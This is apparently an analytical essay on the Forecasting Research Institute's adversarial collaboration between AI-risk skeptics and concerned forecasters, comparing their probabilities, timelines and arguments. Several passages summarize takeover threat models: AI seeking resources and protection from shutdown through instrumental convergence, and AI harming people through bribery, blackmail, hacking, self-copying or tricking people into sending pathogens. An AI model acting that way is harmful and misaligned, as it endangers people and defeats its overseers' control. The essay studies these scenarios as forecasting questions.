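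Skeptics may also learn more by 2030 than they expect. When FRI recalculated the skeptics' value of information (VOI) using the concerned group's probabilities for each event, the median score for the replication question rose about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about the next few years, events will surprise the skeptics, but the skeptics' answers imply that most of them would still put the risk at around 1%.

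### What has happened since

Some of that surprise has already happened. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, including four about AI performance. Three were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the fourth was about the Mathematical Olympiad gold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes.

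| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The four outcomes aren't independent, because they all depended on rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system. Treated as a single outcome, they favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

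That is a reason to trust the experts more on the pace of AI, but it is weak evidence about whose risk estimates are better. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in general did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Overall accuracy did not correlate with views on long-run risk, but many of the questions were about subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so that result could miss a link between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk.

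None of this shows whether people changed their risk estimates as AI beat their forecasts. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to measuring such changes because it has surveyed the same experts and superforecasters regularly since June 2025. In its first three rounds, the two groups mostly agreed about AI progress, and where they differed, experts expected somewhat more. Those rounds covered progress, science and adoption but not catastrophe, so they provide no baseline for risk estimates.

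The closest comparison is between the tournament and FRI's 2026 survey, which defined catastrophe the same way. The median AI expert's estimate for 2100 was 12% in the tournament, while the median expert in 2026 gave 10%, even assuming rapid progress up to 2030. Experts' estimates don't appear to have risen as AI advanced faster than they had forecast. But the tournament recruited many people already worried about existential risk, so if the 2026 sample was less worried, the comparison could hide a real increase.

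## Whether the groups disagree about when or about whether

Even if events before 2030 wouldn't close the gap between the two groups in the collaboration, they might still expect the same dangers at different times. Their answers about the longer term seem to give mixed evidence on this. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists.

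FRI also asked when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count as displacement, AI would have to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", which FRI takes to mean they thought displacement was less than 50% likely ever to happen.

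The agreement about powerful AI is weaker than it looks. FRI asked whether it would exist by 2100, not when it would arrive. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger added that the two sides may have interpreted "95%" of domains differently.

The 405-year difference in displacement dates, however, explains less of the gap in risk than one might expect. If each group thinks displacement has the same chance of happening each year until it does, a median date of 2045 implies about a 91% chance of displacement by 2100, and a median date of 2450 implies about 12%. If existential catastrophe could only follow displacement, these probabilities would make the concerned group's risk estimate about eight times the skeptics', or about ten times if the danger builds up each year after displacement. The actual ratio is about 170. Dates alone could explain all of it only if skeptics put the chance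 of displacement by 2100 at around 0.5%. They might have, because FRI asked them for a year and not for that probability.

### Why skeptics expect a long interval

To find the reasons, FRI read the skeptics' written rationales and held three follow-up calls. Some skeptics thought the remaining 5% of tasks could matter a great deal. They expected a long tail of important work that still needs people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought AI would need physical abilities to control resources and would acquire them later than cognitive ones. Ash doubted that most extinction scenarios could happen without huge advances in robotics, partly from knowing how hard it is to keep machines running.

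Some skeptics also thought that AI might run out of useful training data, or that it needed new conceptual breakthroughs. Even after a breakthrough, businesses and households would take time to adopt the technology. Ash pointed out that the same delay would apply to anything AI invented, including weapons.

People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Subtracting these figures from the forecasts for powerful AI leaves roughly a 70% chance of wide deployment for skeptics and 84% for the concerned group, so non-deployment by itself explains very little of the gap in risk.

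The concerned group replied that extending existing methods might be enough, and that AI could act without robots by bribing or blackmailing people or by working through computer systems. They mainly argued that human-level AI would speed up further AI research. Kim, a skeptic, responded that books helped people write more books and trucks carried parts for more trucks, but neither led to explosive growth. Kim also argued that AI companies don't lack clever people to hire. They employ a few hundred researchers when the world has millions of very clever people, so AI researchers who cost as much as human ones might change little.

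Xander answered that finding and training those millions would take companies years, but they could copy an AI researcher immediately and run it for far less than a salary. Digital minds could also multiply much faster than people, who need about twenty years to raise a new generation. Kim replied that Google could already afford to hire more AI researchers but chose not to, and Dean pointed out that data centres take time and money to build.

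Some concerned participants partly accepted the skeptics' argument about adoption. Quentin called the delay in integrating AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point. But that delay might last decades, which is much shorter than the interval of at least 350 years implied by the skeptics' median dates. FRI calls its explanation of the interval preliminary.

Part of the answer may be that the displacement question depends on more than how capable AI becomes. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study. The reader asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that serve their interests, gradually turning themselves into AI, or choosing trustworthy AI successors. The reader suggested asking instead when AI will be as far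 ahead of today's humans as humans are ahead of field mice.

The objection is a good one because several of the futures that skeptics described involve very capable AI that never displaces anyone. In some, AI remains a tool, much like the internet. In others, it acts independently but humans or other AI systems keep it under control, or humans and AI slowly merge. A skeptic who expects one of these futures could answer "2450" or "never" while also expecting AI to surpass humans within decades. The answer would look like a late timeline but would reflect confidence that people will stay in charge.

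### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

A survey that one of the participants suggested gives the best evidence on whether the skeptics' estimates catch up without the 2100 cut-off. FRI asked for the probability of at least one of six bad outcomes:

- extinction because people misuse AI
- extinction that AI causes intentionally
- extinction that AI causes by accident or as a side effect
- the loss of at least half the population because of AI
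- very low well-being because people misuse AI
- very low well-being because of AI itself

Very low well-being meant that people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country for 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

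FRI subtracts the last row from 100% to get thousand-year totals of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for skeptics. The skeptics' three periods add up to 39.6%, which is not necessarily an error, because medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median total. Suppose one person gives 10% to both an early and a late period, another gives 10% only to the early one, and a third gives 10% only to the late one. The median for each period is 10%, so the medians add up to 20%, but the three people's totals are 20%, 10% and 10%, which have a median of 10%.

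Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups were concerned about AI and disagreed strongly about "the timing of that concern". Rodriguez concluded that skeptics weren't confident things would go well and just thought they would take longer to go badly. The totals of 30% and 40% fit that reading, but they cover many outcomes other than existential catastrophe, so the range of outcomes changed along with the time frame.

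| Forecast | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six outcomes in 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Widening the set of outcomes cuts the ratio by a factor of about 36, and extending the period cuts it by a further factor of 3.5, so most of the narrowing in the ratio comes from widening the outcomes. In percentage points, however, the gap grows when the outcomes widen and shrinks only when the period is extended. Timing therefore matters a good deal to the dispute about whether AI will do serious harm of some kind, but it is much less clear that it matters to the dispute about extinction.

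The forecasts for individual outcomes by 2100 show why.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population halves, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from misuse | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

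Skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about AI making life miserable, for instance through a global surveillance state. Extinction makes up less than 1% of the sum of the skeptics' six medians, and about two-thirds of the sum for the concerned group. If the skeptics' mix of outcomes stayed the same for a thousand years, extinction would account for about 0.2 percentage points of their 30%.

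James said their view of existential risk from AI would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake thought people could probably build AI capable of creating extinction-level technology eventually, but probably not in the next 77 years. Both remarks support the view that the groups disagree about timing. But FRI published separate forecasts of extinction only up to 2100, so its results can't show how much skeptics would raise those estimates over a longer period.

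The forecasts by period also suggest that skeptics don't simply expect the moment the concerned group fears to come later. Their 12% for the 22nd century averages about 0.12% a year, and their 20% for the following 823 years about 0.02% a year. They seem to place the most dangerous century well before their median displacement date, although the last period is so long that its average could hide a peak around 2450. The concerned group gives only 4% to everything after 2100, presumably because it thinks the arrival of very capable AI will settle the matter, whereas skeptics don't seem to expect a single decisive moment.

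On one of the calls, Wesley, from the concerned group, asked whether Blake thought AI far more capable than humans would turn out fine, or would be very bad but wouldn't arrive this century. Blake didn't rule out either possibility, and Wesley couldn't see how that fitted with a risk estimate of one in a thousand.

Someone can reach such a low number by strongly doubting both that dangerous AI will arrive this century and that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. If each had a 3% chance, the risk would be 0.09%. Someone with these views who learned that dangerous AI was certain to arrive this century would raise their estimate to 3%, which is still far below most of the concerned group.

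### Motives, means and resistance

Rosenberg and colleagues consider timelines "an important driver of disagreement", especially timelines for AI that outperforms people at everything that matters. The other drivers they name are whether AI would acquire goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

The disagreement about goals may be the largest of these. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 18 for extinction through human misuse of AI and about 800 for extinction that AI causes intentionally. Both require powerful AI, and the groups gave similar probabilities that it would exist by 2100. An AI would probably have to be more capable to defeat humanity by itself than to help people do it, so differences in timelines could explain some of the larger ratio, but probably not all of it.

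Skeptics argued that an AI could have any number of goals, few of which would require getting rid of humans. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to eradicate them from the planet. Others thought that deception and violence have large downsides, or that AI trained on human data would pick up human values.

The concerned group relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from shutdown. An AI might then kill people because they could interfere, or because it had other uses for the resources that keep them alive. Stella added that building some AI systems with safely limited goals wouldn't be enough, because someone would eventually build one with an unlimited goal and the limited systems might be unable to stop it.

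Skeptics accepted that this was possible but wanted evidence that it was likely. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, but estimated overall existential risk at 0.5%. If an AI seeking extinction were the only route to catastrophe, these estimates would imply about a 3% chance that superintelligent AI would both arrive by 2100 and be able to carry out such a plan.

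Much of the argument about means concerned possible survivors. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people with no road access. Ike noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's population live in rural areas at subsistence level, so more than seven million people might survive in that country alone. Pascal, from the concerned group, expected AI to first drive years of extremely fast growth, which would leave few people in inaccessible places. Vincent thought that AI might not need to be superhuman at much besides hacking if it could also copy itself and trick people into sending it dangerous pathogens.

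The concerned group's median estimate for AI killing more than 60% of humanity was 32 times the skeptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. Judging roughly from this comparison, the difficulty of killing the last survivors seems to account for a factor of about five in the gap between the groups.

James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when AI does something harmful. James also described a warning paradox, in which the more people worry about AI, the more they do to make it safe. James's own estimate was low partly because safety researchers' estimates were high. Riley replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems and that governments have handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly. A company might accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a larger chance of enormous profits.

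Timelines affect all three disagreements to some extent. Slow progress would give researchers more time to understand AI systems' goals and governments more time to write rules, and it would delay the technologies that could reach the last survivors. A skeptic who expects slow progress could therefore give a lower risk estimate. But Blake rated means and intent as about equally important sources of doubt, and later dates do little to resolve doubts about why an AI would want to kill everyone.

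### What each side takes as the default

Participants agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics considered it extraordinary to claim that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Because humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived, the concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter.

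Teshi, from the concerned group, described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. The concerned group did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five independent items with a 50% chance each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. Both methods use the same arithmetic, so the answer depends on which outcome people treat as the default.

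Blake thought the world was too complex for theories of doom to come true as written. Wesley asked why complexity should favour humans when so many of the possible surprises would be bad. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to outcomes nobody had thought of. Neither persuaded the other, and Wesley thought this disagreement accounted for most of the difference between their forecasts.

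Such assumptions could produce the link between timelines and risk without either causing the other. Skeptics tended to believe that complex processes such as technological development and social change take a long time. Someone who believes this will probably give late dates for advanced AI and also doubt that any technology could destroy humanity quickly. Evidence that persuaded them to expect advanced AI sooner might leave most of their other doubts in place, unless it also convinced them that the world changes faster than they had thought.

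Beliefs unrelated to AI could help test this. Karger hoped to find out whether people who worry about AI also think the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If they do, part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is. FRI doesn't know why people's starting beliefs differ so much, but it suggests training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. Each side also gave little weight to the other's judgement, which FRI takes as evidence that they disagree about more than facts about AI.

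### Whether skeptics know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests the simpler explanation that many AI experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research on it. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their familiarity with four AI safety concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

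About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others saw it as an agent likely to develop drives. This split resembles the collaboration's disagreement about goals.

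Worry about AI could easily lead people to read about it, rather than the other way around. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and such people are probably both well read on the subject and worried. Only about 10% of those invited took part. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear difference in how much the texts changed people's views.

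The collaboration was a much stronger test of whether knowledge changes minds than having people read a short text. Several of its skeptics discussed instrumental convergence in detail, yet the group's median estimate had barely moved after eight weeks of reading and debate. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts have never taken the risk seriously, but it doesn't explain these skeptics' doubts.

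Field found a strong link between views on risk and "timelines", but the timelines question was about when people *should* build AGI, not when they will. The item closest to a forecast was the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Overall, 42% agreed, and academics agreed much more than safety researchers did, averaging 3.18 on a five-point scale compared with 1.86. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, so two people who both expect AGI in 2060 could answer differently.
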